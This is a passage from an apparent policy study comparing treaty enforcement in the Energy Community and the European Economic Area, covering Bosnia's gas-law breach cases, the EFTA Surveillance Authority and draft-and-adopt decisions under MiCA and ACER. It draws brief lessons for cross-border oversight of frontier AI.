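Nine of those 24 decisions dated from 2021 or 2022, so those governments had had little time to respond. But even among the 20 breaches that ministers had declared by the end of 2020, 15 remained unresolved.

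Some states have since complied. The June 2026 register shows that Serbia had ended two of the breaches in the older group, including one in an electricity case the Secretariat registered in 2008. According to the Energy Community's case summary, Montenegro has also adopted the EU's rules against manipulation of wholesale energy markets, following a 2021 breach decision. Compliance can come long after the first letter, and by then it is hard to know how much the procedure contributed.

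### Bosnia and Herzegovina, from the first letter to the lapse of sanctions

Most of Bosnia and Herzegovina's territory belongs to two self-governing entities, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and Republika Srpska. In 2011 the country had no state-level gas law, and the Federation had no gas regulator. On 7 October that year the Secretariat sent the opening letter in case ECS-8/11.

The reasoned opinion came more than fifteen months later, on 24 January 2013. The two-month limits apply to the government's replies, not to the Secretariat's next step. According to the Energy Community's history of the case, the ministry responsible for energy had acknowledged by the time of the opinion that work on a gas law was deadlocked. The Secretariat submitted its reasoned request in May, the Advisory Committee gave its opinion on 11 September, and ministers declared a breach on 24 October 2013,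 just over two years after the first letter.

Ministers gave Bosnia until June 2014 to comply and warned that they would treat further failure as a serious and persistent breach. They made that finding in September 2014 and ordered the country to adopt a law that met the EU's 2009 gas rules. The case had begun over a 2003 directive, an earlier version of those rules, which Bosnia had never fully applied.

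In October 2015 ministers imposed measures on Bosnia and Herzegovina under Article 92. *New Energy Community sanctions for Bosnia and Herzegovina?*, in Balkan Green Energy News, describes them as the organisation's first sanctions against the country, set to last a year. In October 2016, after progress in talks between Bosnia's governments, ministers agreed to pause the measures until 31 March 2017. They also invited the EU to suspend financial support for Bosnia in the fields that the treaty covers. This was the closest they came to a financial penalty, and they had to rely on the EU to impose it.

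No state gas law followed, and the measures took effect again on 1 April 2017. Janez Kopač, then director of the Secretariat, told Balkan Green Energy News that he saw a "blatant lack of political will" and that the request for common gas rules dated from 2007.

Two more cases had meanwhile reached the same stage. In ECS-2/13, Bosnia had failed to keep heavy fuel oil with more than 1% sulphur and gas oil with more than 0.1% off its market. Ministers declared a breach in October 2016 and a serious and persistent one in November 2018, according to the Energy Community's summary. In ECS-6/16, Bosnia had not adopted the EU's 2009 electricity and gas laws by the deadline of 1 January 2015. Ministers also declared that breach in October 2016 and later found it serious and persistent.

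The Secretariat asked for measures in all three cases in October 2019, but ministers failed to reach unanimity that December. The existing measures in the gas case therefore lapsed, and ministers imposed none in the other two. On 29 December 2020, ministers restored the measures, applied them to all three cases and suspended Bosnia's right to vote on breaches under Article 91 or Article 92. In August 2022 the Secretariat asked for an extension and for additional measures. The Energy Community's case history gives the outcome as "lack of unanimity", and the measures lapsed again.

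The case history doesn't record who objected. But taking away Bosnia's vote on breaches suggests a concern that Bosnia and Serbia might protect each other, since both had serious breach cases against them. Excluding a state from voting on its own case doesn't prevent this.

Like Bosnia, North Macedonia failed to adopt the 2009 electricity and gas laws by the deadline. Ministers declared both states in breach on 14 October 2016, and the Secretariat began Article 92 cases against both on 12 October 2017. The Energy Community has closed North Macedonia's case, which under its rules means that the state complied. Bosnia's case was still open in June 2026. The law and the procedure were the same, so the difference probably lies in domestic politics. North Macedonia's government could take a bill to a single parliament, but Bosnia's government needed agreement between entities that disagreed about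 who should regulate gas.

Losing the country's vote in Vienna puts little pressure on an entity government that opposes a state gas law, particularly if it didn't want the country to vote for more EU energy law. All three cases were still open in June 2026, almost fifteen years after the first letter. Bosnia had the lowest implementation score of any Contracting Party in 2025, at 26%, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2025). In December 2025 ministers declared Bosnia in breach twice more, for failing to adopt the electricity package and the gas supply rules.

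### The decisions of December 2025

Bosnia's constitution makes it an unusual case, but the procedure is slow for other states too, as the ministers' decisions of 18 December 2025 show. In ECS-2/21, the Energy Community (2025) held Serbia responsible for the inaction of its grid operator and energy regulator, which had neglected rules including a duty to offer traders as much capacity on cross-border lines as safe operation allows. The Secretariat registered the case in 2021 and submitted its reasoned request on 12 July 2024, and the decision came 17 months later. By then Serbia had written the whole electricity package into national law, so a state can be ahead of the others in adopting laws and still fail to apply them.

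Kosovo and Ukraine committed a simpler breach by failing to pass the laws needed for the electricity package by 31 December 2023. The Secretariat submitted its requests five months after that deadline. Although the laws were clearly missing, the decisions on Kosovo (Energy Community, 2025) and Ukraine (Energy Community, 2025) came almost two years after the deadline.

| Case | Reasoned request | Advisory Committee's opinion | Ministers' decision |
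|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia, cross-border electricity (ECS-2/21) | 12 July 2024 | 25 November 2024 | 18 December 2025 |
| Kosovo, electricity package (ECS-8/24) | 29 May 2024 | 24 November 2024 | 18 December 2025 |
| Ukraine, electricity package (ECS-13/24) | 29 May 2024 | 24 November 2024 | 18 December 2025 |

The lawyers took four to six months, and the ministers took almost 13 more. Ministers met on 12 December 2024, less than three weeks after these opinions, but left the cases until the following year's meeting. When a council takes its formal decisions once a year, a case that isn't ready for one meeting must wait another year.

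The Advisory Committee gave 27 opinions in November 2024. Matching them to the register by country and subject shows that, by June 2026, seven had led to breach decisions, three cases had closed without one, and 17 were still pending. Some of that delay may be deliberate, since a government with a bill in parliament has reason to ask for more time. Moldova and Serbia did complete their electricity laws while their cases were pending. Since November 2024 the Committee has given nine more opinions, three of them on Bosnia.

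The decisions on Serbia, Kosovo and Ukraine all required immediate compliance and reports on progress during 2026. Ministers also invited the Secretariat to begin an Article 92 case if a breach continued after 1 July 2026. The Energy Community's case files list Kosovo and Ukraine as not having complied after the decision. But Ukraine's parliament passed its electricity law in April 2026, so either the law doesn't fully resolve the breach or the file is out of date.

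This pace would be a serious weakness for AI. The EU's code of practice calls for a first report within five days if someone steals a model's weights. A finding two years later that the host country had never required such reports would come too late to help. The Permanent High Level Group's power to order interim measures is a better starting point, but those measures are still directed at governments.

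### The argument for a court and for fines

The main objection to this system is that politicians judge one another. Each of the nine Contracting Parties has had at least one breach decision against it, so a minister who votes against a neighbour knows that the neighbour may soon vote on their own country. A majority can still declare a breach, and has done so 47 times. But decisions that carry consequences fall under Article 92, where a single government can block them.

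A court would remove both problems, because it could hear cases when they were ready instead of waiting for an annual meeting, and no government could block its judgments to protect an ally. The parties could create their own court, as the EEA EFTA states did, or use the EU's Court of Justice. Using the EU's court would be cheaper and would keep interpretation uniform, but the Contracting Parties would be submitting to a court on which none of them has a judge.

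A court alone might not improve compliance much. In the cases described here, the law was rarely in doubt. Bosnia's ministry conceded the deadlock over gas, and Kosovo's missing laws were documented. The Advisory Committee already holds hearings and gives legal opinions, and 15 of the 20 older breaches continued after it had done so and ministers had agreed.

Fines would add the missing pressure, because a daily penalty makes delay expensive and gives a finance minister a reason to care about an energy law. Collecting the money from a government that refuses to pay would be harder. The EU could deduct it from the financial support it gives that government, much as ministers suggested for Bosnia in 2016, but this would work only for states that receive a lot of support. In Bosnia, a fine on the state might also not affect the entity that was blocking the law. And a government facing a large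 fine could leave the treaty with six months' notice.

A more modest reform would let a large majority impose Article 92 measures. This would probably have kept the sanctions on Bosnia in place in 2019 and 2022, though it would not have made them stronger. Like creating a court or introducing fines, it would require a treaty amendment. Article 100 requires amendments to be unanimous, so the states with the most to lose from tougher enforcement would all have to agree.

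Defenders of the present system can reply that most disputes end before ministers have to decide. On this view, the procedure mainly organises negotiation. The Secretariat helps governments draft laws, warns them when they fall behind and goes to ministers only when that fails. The Energy Community Secretariat's *Annual Report on the Activities of the Energy Community 2024–2025* (2025) describes its work similarly and records preliminary procedures in ten cases over the year and a reasoned opinion in only one.

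The count supports this reply only on a generous reading. Of the 213 registered cases, 123 (58%) ended without a decision. But 80 of those closed before the Secretariat sent an opening letter, and the register doesn't show whether the government complied quickly or the complaint had no merit. Of the 90 finished cases that the Secretariat did open, 43 ended without a decision and 47 led to a breach decision. Even those 43 are not all enforcement successes, because the Secretariat can also close a case when a government makes a credible promise or shows that the accusation was wrong.

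Early settlement has also become less common. Among finished cases that the Secretariat registered before 2018, 31 of 52 (60%) ended before a decision. Among those registered since then, 12 of 38 (32%) did. Part of the fall may be because the Secretariat goes straight to a reasoned request when a law is missing, which leaves less time to settle. The 25 pending cases could raise the recent figure, but only to 59% even if all of them ended without a breach decision.

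The prospect of a vote does seem to get some governments to comply. In two cases against Serbia, on state aid and competition, the Secretariat withdrew its request after the Advisory Committee had given its opinion, because Serbia had corrected the breaches. That prospect may be enough for a government that is able to comply and cares about its reputation. Bosnia's gas case, however, has been through every stage the treaty offers, so ministers have no further step to take.

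## The European Economic Area and its surveillance body

Unlike the Energy Community, the European Economic Area (EEA) has a court and a surveillance body that can bring governments before it. The EEA has extended the EU's internal market to Norway and Iceland since 1994 and to Liechtenstein since 1995. All three belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a small trade bloc whose fourth member, Switzerland, stayed out of the EEA. EU documents therefore call the three the EEA EFTA states.

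The *Agreement on the European Economic Area* aims to create a "homogeneous" area in which everyone follows the same rules, and it covers far more law than the Energy Community's treaty. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Internal Market Scoreboard* (2026) counts 820 directives and 5,124 regulations on the internal market in the agreement on 31 May 2026. The EEA is therefore a better test than the Energy Community of whether a treaty community can keep up with a large body of law that changes every week.

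### From an EU act to national law

A new EU act has no legal force in the three states until the EEA Joint Committee, made up of officials from both sides, adds it to the Agreement, a step called incorporation. The two sides must first decide whether the act concerns the Agreement. The Commission labels a proposal "text with EEA relevance" when it thinks so, but experts from the three states make their own assessment and may conclude that some or all of the act falls outside the internal market.

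If the act is relevant, officials draft a decision that adds it to one of the Agreement's annexes and sets out any adaptation text, meaning changes to the act's wording for the EEA EFTA states. Some adaptations only extend a deadline or correct a reference. Others replace the European Commission with a different authority, and those can take years to negotiate.

The Joint Committee decides by consensus, and the three states must take a common position. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, can therefore hold up an act for Norway as well, whereas in the Energy Community a majority can bind a state that voted no. The EU also has to agree to every adaptation, so the three states aren't responsible for all of the delay.

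Technical acts can be incorporated into the EEA Agreement quickly. In February 2026 the EEA Joint Committee (2026) incorporated a Commission decision on lorry emissions that was less than five months old. The committee added 55 acts at its meeting on 5 June, most of them on food and animal feed, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* (2026).

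Article 103 lets a state make its agreement conditional on its own constitutional requirements, which usually means a vote in parliament. Norway's parliament must consent if a decision requires a change in the law or is especially important, and a transfer of significant powers to an international body needs a three-quarters majority. If approval is still pending after six months, the decision applies provisionally unless a state gives notice that it cannot accept this. According to the EEA Council's *Progress Report by the EEA Joint Committee* (2026), 26 decisions had been waiting longer than six months on 15 April 2026, up from 19 the previous October.

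A decision in force doesn't always change national law by itself. Article 7 requires each state to make an EU regulation part of its legal order "as such", without rewording it, but lets the state choose how to put a directive into effect. In Liechtenstein, regulations become law automatically once the Joint Committee's decision is published. Norway and Iceland have to adopt a legal measure for each one.

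The Data Governance Act, an EU regulation on sharing data, shows how long this route can take. The EU adopted it in May 2022 and began applying it in September 2023, but the Joint Committee did not incorporate it until late 2025, about three and a half years after adoption. By then the Commission had proposed to repeal the act and move its main rules into another law.

Amendments and delegated acts go through the same process, so a change to the AI Act's compute threshold would also have to wait for a Joint Committee decision.

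### Influence in place of a vote

The three states have no vote on EU law, but Article 99 of the Agreement requires the Commission to consult their experts informally while drafting it, as it consults experts from EU members, and to send the states its proposals. Their officials also sit on many of the committees that help the Commission write detailed rules. The EEA Council (2025), the twice-yearly meeting of ministers from both sides, calls this involvement "decision-shaping".

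Governments can also send the EU a formal position paper, called an EEA EFTA Comment. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the Joint Committee took note of five of these, on subjects from vehicle inspections to a proposed EU law on space. The three states also take part in 19 EU agencies and 15 EU spending programmes. Under a separate arrangement, they are contributing €3.268 billion to 15 poorer EU members for 2021 to 2028.

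These rights are strongest early in the process and weakest at the end, when the European Parliament and the Council negotiate the final text. For example, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the compute threshold emerged from the final negotiations in December 2023. A Norwegian expert who advised the Commission on its draft would have had no occasion to comment on either.

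### Two pillars

Once a rule is in the Agreement, the Commission checks that EU members follow it, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) does the same for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Court of Justice hears cases on the EU side, and the EFTA Court hears cases on the EFTA side. Lawyers call this the two-pillar system. Under it, the three states do not have to submit to institutions in which they have no members, something the Norwegian and Icelandic constitutions restrict.

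A College of three members, one nominated by each state, leads the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) and must act independently of all three governments. ESA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 90 staff and a budget of about €23 million, of which Norway pays 89%. The Energy Community's Secretariat might favour the EU, which pays for it. ESA might instead favour a state it supervises, because Norway is both its largest funder and the country with the most open cases against it.

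ESA can open a case after a complaint, on its own initiative, or after comparing national law with the EEA text. If it suspects a breach, it sends the government a letter of formal notice. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, ESA issues a reasoned opinion and can then take the case to the EFTA Court. The early steps resemble those in the Energy Community, but ESA doesn't need ministers' approval to go to court. On 11 March 2026, ESA's College decided to take Norway to court for failing to implement a directive on clean road vehicles, according to the EFTA Surveillance Authority's *College Meeting Minutes* (2026).

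ESA also has direct power over companies. In competition cases it can inspect companies unannounced and fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, and in 2020 it fined the Norwegian telecoms group Telenor €112 million. It can also order companies to repay unlawful state aid. In 2025 it adopted 13 decisions on Norway's electricity market in cooperation with the EU's energy agency.

The European Economic Area (EEA) is the closest existing model for enforcing frontier AI duties outside the EU. Its surveillance body, the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA), can already impose heavier fines than the AI Act provides for. Providing expertise would be harder, because ESA's 90 staff already cover subjects as different as bank capital and salmon parasites, and evaluating a frontier model takes specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

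The EFTA Court, which has one judge from each state, gave 33 judgments in 2025, 20 in infringement cases and 13 as advisory opinions. A state that loses an infringement case must comply, but the EFTA Court, unlike the EU's Court of Justice, cannot fine it. If the state does nothing, ESA has to start a new infringement procedure. In 2025 ESA sent Norway a new letter of formal notice because the country still hadn't complied with a judgment on data links between aircraft and air traffic control.

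Private claims for damages partly make up for the missing fines. Erla María Sveinbjörnsdóttir, an Icelandic woman, lost wages when her employer went bankrupt, and she had no cover because Iceland had implemented a directive on wage guarantees incorrectly. In 1998 the EFTA Court held in her case that a state must compensate people for losses caused by such failures, although the Agreement doesn't mention this duty. The principle works well when a breach costs identifiable people money, but it would help less if a government failed to collect reports on AI incidents, since hardly anyone could prove a loss.

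A national judge who is unsure what an EEA rule means can ask the EFTA Court for an advisory opinion, which carries great weight but isn't binding. In the EU, the highest national courts generally have to refer such questions to the Court of Justice, whose answers bind them. The EFTA Court must follow Court of Justice rulings from before the EEA Agreement was signed in May 1992, and must take "due account" of later ones. The Energy Community's treaty has no such cut-off, so the EEA gives its non-EU members somewhat more room to differ from the Court of Justice.

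### What the scoreboard measures

Twice a year, ESA publishes the "transposition deficit", the share of acts that a state has failed to report as implemented on time. The figures for 31 May 2026 are low.

| | Iceland | Liechtenstein | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue directives | 11 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) | 6 (0.7%) |
| Average delay for these directives | 16.8 months | 16.2 months | 23.4 months |
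| Overdue regulations | 36 (0.7%) | Apply automatically | 35 (0.7%) |
| Cases of incorrect implementation or application at infringement stage, end of 2025 | 22 | 3 | 11 |

The average deficit was 0.9% for directives and 0.7% for regulations, against ESA's target of 0.5%. Iceland had cut its overdue regulations from 108 to 36 since the previous scoreboard. Even the best performer in the Energy Community is much further behind. The two systems measure different things, but that can't explain such a large gap. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are rich countries with experienced civil services, and they stand to lose access to their main market.

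The deficit covers only acts that the Joint Committee has already incorporated. In spring 2026, some 600 others, equal to about a tenth of the acts on the scoreboard, were still waiting to be incorporated. The figures also depend on what governments report. Norway told ESA in 2023 that it had fully implemented the EU's revised rules on workers posted abroad. In October 2025, ESA concluded that Norway had not, and opened proceedings.

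ESA says that under 2% of its internal-market cases reach the EFTA Court, and it credits its dialogue with governments. In 2025 it closed 73 cases that concerned complaints, checks on national law, or incorrect implementation or application, and only 13 of them had reached formal proceedings. The number of open cases of these kinds nevertheless rose from 199 to 228, because complaints more than doubled. ESA had another 124 cases open over late implementation, down from 138.

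Some of the cases that reach the Court concern fields close to AI. In 2025 ESA took Norway and Iceland to the Court for not implementing the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Also that year, it took Norway to the Court for not implementing the first EU directive on network security and an accompanying regulation. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) on that regulation came on 11 March 2026, when the regulation was eight years old.

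### The Norwegian social security scandal

In October 2019 the Norwegian government announced that NAV, the country's labour and welfare agency, had been misapplying EEA law for years. An EU regulation that had been part of Norwegian law since June 2012 allows people to keep certain benefits, such as sickness pay, while they stay in another EEA country. NAV still required recipients to stay in Norway. It demanded repayment from people who had travelled, and it reported some of them to the police for fraud. By the government's first count, about 2,400 people had faced wrongful demands for repayment and at least 48 had been convicted, 36 of whom had received prison sentences.

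An official inquiry concluded in August 2020 that the practice had conflicted with EEA law since 1994. It called its report *Blindsonen* ("The Blind Zone") because the ministry, prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and legal scholars had all overlooked the problem. A tribunal that hears benefit appeals began ruling against NAV in 2017, but the agency didn't change its practice until 2019. The criminal courts had convicted people without asking the EFTA Court how to interpret the rules. Norway's Supreme Court asked the EFTA Court in 2020, in the case of a man convicted for drawing benefits while staying in Italy, and acquitted him in July 2021 after the EFTA Court answered.

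ESA had supervised Norway throughout those 25 years without ever taking it to court over the practice. Its usual checks were poorly suited to finding the error. Norway had copied the regulation into its law word for word, so the scoreboard had no failure to record, but caseworkers and courts misapplied the text. Complaints might have exposed the error, but the people affected had little reason to complain because the welfare agency, the police and often their own lawyers had told them the law was not on their side.

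ESA can find failures that nobody has complained about when EEA law gives it the task of inspecting, so the affair doesn't show that surveillance bodies are useless. After an audit in November 2022, ESA concluded that laying hens in Norway had lived below minimum welfare standards for a long time. It returned in 2025 and found that controls had improved. By then Norway had dealt with 48 of the 54 recommendations from ESA's food and veterinary audits of 2018 to 2022, while Iceland still had 28 of 98 open.

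If ESA only compared legal texts, AI incident reporting would be closer to the benefits case than to the hens case. A national authority could adopt the EU's definition of a serious incident and then read it so narrowly that companies reported almost nothing. The people harmed would rarely know that a model had been involved, let alone that someone should have filed a report. To detect the problem, ESA would need the right to examine the authority's files and the reports it had rejected.

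### The power to suspend part of the Agreement

If the Joint Committee cannot agree to incorporate an act, Article 102 of the *Agreement on the European Economic Area* gives the EU a remedy. The committee first assesses which part of an annex the act would directly affect. It must then look for another way to keep the Agreement working, such as recognising the three states' existing rules as equivalent. It has until six months after a party refers the matter to it or until the EU act enters into force, whichever is later.

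If the committee hasn't decided by then, the affected part of the annex is "provisionally suspended" after another six months, though never before the EU implements the act. People and companies keep the rights they have already acquired. A parliament's refusal to consent under Article 103 can lead to the same result. On paper this is a strong sanction, because the suspension takes effect unless the committee agrees to prevent it.

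No suspension has ever taken effect. The EU threatened one over its 2004 directive on the free movement of citizens, and the Joint Committee incorporated the directive in December 2007. In 2011 Norway's government announced that it would refuse a directive opening postal services to full competition. A new government dropped the objection in 2013, and the directive became part of Norwegian law in 2016, six years late according to Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard*.

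The EU has good reasons to avoid suspension. Suspending the rules on, say, banking would shut EU banks out of Norway as well as Norwegian banks out of the EU. The committee also has to assess which part of the annex is affected, so the EU needs some cooperation from the states it wants to penalise. And the six months begin only with a formal referral, so both sides can keep talking for years before then.

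The EU has been less hesitant in trade disputes. In November 2025 the Commission used Article 112, a safeguard clause for serious economic difficulties, for the first time, to restrict imports of ferro-alloys, metals used in making steel. According to the minutes from the EEA Council (2026), Iceland's foreign minister, Þorgerður Katrín Gunnarsdóttir, angrily accused the EU of suspending "fundamental rights" under the Agreement. The measure had nothing to do with late incorporation, but it weakened the bargain behind the EEA, in which the three states accept EU law in return for secure access to the EU's market.

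### Two readings of the backlog

On 8 April 2026, 595 EU acts were awaiting incorporation after their compliance date in the EU had passed. Of these, 214 were less than six months overdue and 381 had been waiting longer. The EEA Council's *Progress report of the EEA Joint Committee* (2025) gave a total of 615 for the previous October. Euractiv put the figure at a record 671 in September 2026, compared with 506 in 2014.

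Nicolas von Lingen, who heads the Commission unit responsible for the EEA, sees this as a legal failure. He told a seminar that month that some people assume a built-in delay that the Agreement doesn't mention. Article 102 supports his reading, since it requires the Joint Committee to decide "as closely as possible" to the EU's adoption of an act so that the act can apply everywhere at the same time. A company in a state two years behind may face lighter duties than its competitors while selling into the same market. Courts and regulators also work from different versions of the same law.

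Norway's government has put the EU's main electricity market rules on hold until after the parliamentary term that ends in 2029. Energi og Klima's *EU-politiker Villy Søvndal om Norges EØS-etterslep* reported in November 2026 that David McAllister, who chairs the European Parliament's foreign affairs committee, fears Britain and Switzerland will copy Norway's deliberate delays.

EFTA officials blame the volume of new EU acts. Marit Schage Andria, who runs the internal market division at EFTA's secretariat, told the same seminar that EFTA registered a record 807 new acts in 2025, compared with 300 or 400 a year a decade earlier, and that each now tends to cut across several fields. Judging by its reports, the Joint Committee incorporated at least 588 acts that year. It has been speeding up, but the EU is still producing new acts faster than the Committee incorporates them.

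Delay can also be defended as a consequence of requiring the states' consent. Incorporation is the one point at which the three states can refuse an EU law or insist on changes, and their parliaments would have nothing left to decide if they had to accept every act on the EU's timetable. Some of the oldest disputes concern standards the states consider better than the EU's. Norway guarantees bank deposits up to a much higher limit than the EU directive of 2014 allows, and it has resisted a 2016 regulation on offshore helicopter flights because unions and oil companies feared weaker safety rules. Both acts were still on the Joint Committee's list of unresolved files in May 2026.

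Each reading fits a different part of the backlog. Hundreds of the waiting acts are probably routine measures, such as new lists of chemical limits, that a government can accept without years of democratic reflection. More staff would help with those, and Villy Søvndal, a Danish member of the European Parliament, has suggested that the EU provide some. The consent argument applies to a much smaller group. In November 2025 the Commission counted 53 pending acts from before 2021. The oldest file still under discussion the following May was a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food, and a staff shortage can't explain a delay of more than twenty years.

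The backlog has begun to affect whether the EU will use this model again. Norway is negotiating to join the EU's arrangements for health emergencies and wants a two-pillar solution, in which it makes its own decisions at the same time as the EU. In October 2026, according to Energi og Klima's *EUs tydelige beskjed*, von Lingen put the backlog at 677 acts and asked members of the European Parliament whether the same model could work for health or the EU needed a more effective one. A government that proposed a two-pillar treaty for frontier AI could expect the same question, since governments may have only days to respond to a dangerous AI model, as with an epidemic.

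## How EU regulators' decisions take effect in the EEA

When the EEA began in 1994, the European Commission was almost the only EU body that made binding decisions about individual companies, and ESA could do the same work for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The EU has since given such powers to specialised agencies. The European Banking Authority (EBA) can fine the issuer of a large crypto-asset. ACER, the energy regulators' agency, can settle a dispute between two countries' regulators about a shared power line. These decisions take effect inside the EU without the agreement of any national authority.

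The three states have no vote in these agencies and cannot easily accept orders from bodies they don't belong to. Article 115 of Norway's constitution allows large transfers of power only to an organisation that Norway belongs to or is joining, and only if three-quarters of those voting in the Storting, Norway's parliament, agree. If all 169 members vote, 43 can block such a transfer. A simple majority is enough under Article 26 if the transfer is "of limited significance", according to the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023).

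In October 2014, finance ministers from the EU and the three states agreed on a solution to the problem for financial supervision. Under this draft-and-adopt method, the EU agency writes the decision and ESA adopts it, which gives it legal force in the three states. Their companies therefore answer to an institution that their own governments set up, while the EU agency supplies the expertise. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/735* (2026) still treats the 2014 agreement as the guide to interpreting new rules.

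### When a crypto token becomes "significant"

The EU's regulation on markets in crypto-assets (MiCA) shows the method in detail. Part of it covers stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value. An e-money token tracks a single official currency, such as the euro, and an asset-referenced token tracks something else, such as gold or a basket of currencies. A national authority normally supervises the issuer. If the token meets at least three criteria from a list that includes having more than 10 million holders, the European Banking Authority (EBA) can classify it as "significant" and take over much of the supervision.

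The EU adopted MiCA on 31 May 2023, and the EEA Joint Committee (2025) decided to incorporate it on 20 February 2025. The three states then had to complete their constitutional procedures. MiCA became part of the EEA Agreement on 24 June 2025, according to FMA Liechtenstein's *Incorporation of MiCAR into the EEA Agreement* (2025), a notice from the country's financial regulator.

Just under 25 months is quick for an act that gives ESA new powers, and one reason is probably that officials had a template. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the adaptation text "replicates in essence the financial services approach" to the roles of ESA and the EU agencies. The Commission considered that the text went beyond technical adaptation, so it had to ask the Council to approve the EU's position. Most of the adaptations insert ESA's name next to an EU body's.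 A few make local changes. For example, a crypto company can meet the requirement for a resident director with someone who lives in Switzerland, presumably for Liechtenstein's benefit.

If a company in one of the three states issues an asset-referenced token that grows large, the classification proceeds as follows:

1. ESA concludes that the token meets the criteria.
2. EBA prepares a draft decision and sends it to the issuer, the issuer's national authority, ESA and the European Central Bank (ECB). In some cases another central bank receives it too.
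3. They have 20 working days to comment in writing.
4. EBA considers the comments and prepares a draft for ESA to adopt.
5. ESA adopts the decision "without undue delay".

The same steps apply to classifying e-money tokens as significant and to removing the classification once a token has shrunk. An issuer can also ask for significant status from the start, and EBA then has 20 working days to prepare its first draft.

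ESA then acts as supervisor in EBA's place. It can demand information, inspect premises, fine the issuer and impose periodic penalties, but it bases all these measures on EBA drafts too. EBA's staff can assist with investigations and inspections, and they have a right to take part if EBA asks. ESA charges the issuer a supervision fee and passes it on to EBA, which suggests that EBA does most of the supervisory work.

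ESA does not appear to have classified any token as significant yet, so the procedure is complete on paper but has apparently not been used on a crypto company.

### When the European Central Bank disagrees

The ECB has a separate role in MiCA, mostly before a token reaches the market. When a company in the EU applies to issue an asset-referenced token, the ECB gives the national authority an opinion on the risks to payment systems and monetary policy. If the opinion is negative on those grounds, the authority must refuse the application. For the three EEA EFTA states, ESA gives this opinion instead. The ECB assists ESA, and the two must aim for a common position.

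If they cannot agree, the ECB may send a dissenting opinion to the EEA Joint Committee. The ECB's president or ESA's College can then ask the governments to refer the matter to the committee, which handles it under Article 111, the Agreement's dispute settlement procedure. Any party to the Agreement can also refer the matter on its own initiative. Because the committee decides by consensus, a hard disagreement could leave a company waiting a long time.

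This procedure covers ESA's opinions and its estimates of how much people use a token for payments, but not the decision to classify a token as significant. The ECB, like the others who receive the draft, can only comment on that decision.

The parties made an exception for tokens that reference the euro. The ECB gives its opinion on these directly to the national authority, and ESA gives none. A negative ECB opinion can therefore oblige Norway's financial regulator to turn down a Norwegian company, although Norway has no say in running the ECB. The exception is narrow and easy to defend, because the euro is the EU's own currency. But it suggests that the EU will insist on deciding for itself when it sees a vital interest at stake, and that the three states will sometimes accept this.

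### How much ESA decides for itself

Formally, EBA drafts a classification only after ESA has concluded that the token meets the criteria, and there is no decision until ESA adopts one. Adopting a decision "on the basis of" EBA's draft does not have to mean copying it. A company that objects can sue only ESA, and only in the EFTA Court, so ESA must be able to defend the reasoning as its own.

ESA has more independence in cases that could lead to a fine. It must appoint an investigator who has had no part in supervising the company and works independently of both EBA and ESA's College. ESA can rely only on findings the company has had a chance to comment on, except in an emergency. It may then adopt an interim decision first and hear the company afterwards.

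In practice, most of the pressure on the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) is to sign the drafts it receives from the European Banking Authority (EBA). In a fining case, EBA writes the analysis, collects comments and hears the company before sending ESA a draft. ESA, which has a small staff, must then act without undue delay. If it rejected a draft, the same kind of token could be treated differently in the EU and in the EEA's EFTA states, which the EEA Agreement exists to prevent. The MiCA decision contains no special procedure for a rejected draft, although a government could raise the dispute in the EEA Joint Committee.

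Outsiders would also find it hard to judge how closely ESA had checked a draft. A company under investigation can see the files of both EBA and ESA, but not their internal preparatory documents, where any disagreement would be most likely to appear. The EFTA Court can annul ESA's decision, but it has no authority over EBA, which wrote the draft.

ESA can probably do no more than veto a draft decision and ask for a better one. The veto is still useful because it can stop a decision that is plainly unlawful or based on a mistake about local facts. But ESA is too small to produce its own analysis of a stablecoin's reserves, let alone of an AI model.

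The parties seem content with the arrangement, since they keep extending it. In spring 2026 the Joint Committee adopted Decision No 88/2026, which the EEA Council lists among the year's important decisions. Under the draft the Council of the European Union approved in March, ESA supervises companies that publish or report data on securities trades, using drafts from ESMA, the EU's securities agency. The main EU regulation behind the change dates from December 2019, more than six years earlier, so having a template does not guarantee quick adoption.

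Under the same draft, if ESA needs a national court's permission to inspect a company's premises, the judge may check that ESA's decision is authentic and that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the file. Only the EFTA Court can review whether ESA's decision is lawful. Draft-and-adopt therefore moves some power from national courts to the EFTA Court, as well as from national regulators to ESA.

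### Energy decisions that go through ESA

The EU founded ACER in 2009 as part of its third energy market package, a set of laws to open up electricity and gas markets. The energy regulators of the three EEA EFTA states have no vote on ACER's Board of Regulators, so the parties agreed that ACER could not bind them. When a matter involves one of these states, ACER prepares a draft decision, on its own initiative or at ESA's request. ESA gives the national regulators a deadline for comments, based on how urgent and complex the matter is, and then adopts the decision. A regulator that disagrees can ask ESA to reconsider.

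ESA and ACER must keep their decisions on similar matters consistent. The requirement makes sense for a power line between Norway and Germany, where conflicting decisions would be useless, but it also leaves ESA little room to depart from ACER's draft.

| | Significant crypto tokens | Cross-border energy |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the decision | EBA | ACER |
| Time for comments | 20 working days | ESA sets the limit case by case |
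| Adopts the decision | ESA | ESA |
| Who must obey it | The company that issues the token | The national energy regulator |

In energy, ESA addresses its decision to the national regulator, which then has to apply it to grid companies. Under MiCA, ESA can give orders to a company directly. The energy arrangement is milder, yet it has caused far more trouble in Norway, because electricity bills affect many more Norwegians than rules for stablecoin issuers do.

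ESA's decisions on Norway's electricity market in 2025 suggest that this route works as a matter of administration.

### The Norwegian case against ACER

The EEA Joint Committee incorporated the third energy package on 5 May 2017, almost eight years after the EU adopted it. That November, Erna Solberg's government asked the Storting, Norway's parliament, for its consent through a foreign ministry proposal, *Samtykke til godkjenning av EØS-komiteens beslutning nr. 93/2017* (2017). The Storting consented in 2018 by a simple majority, using the procedure in Article 26 of the Norwegian constitution.

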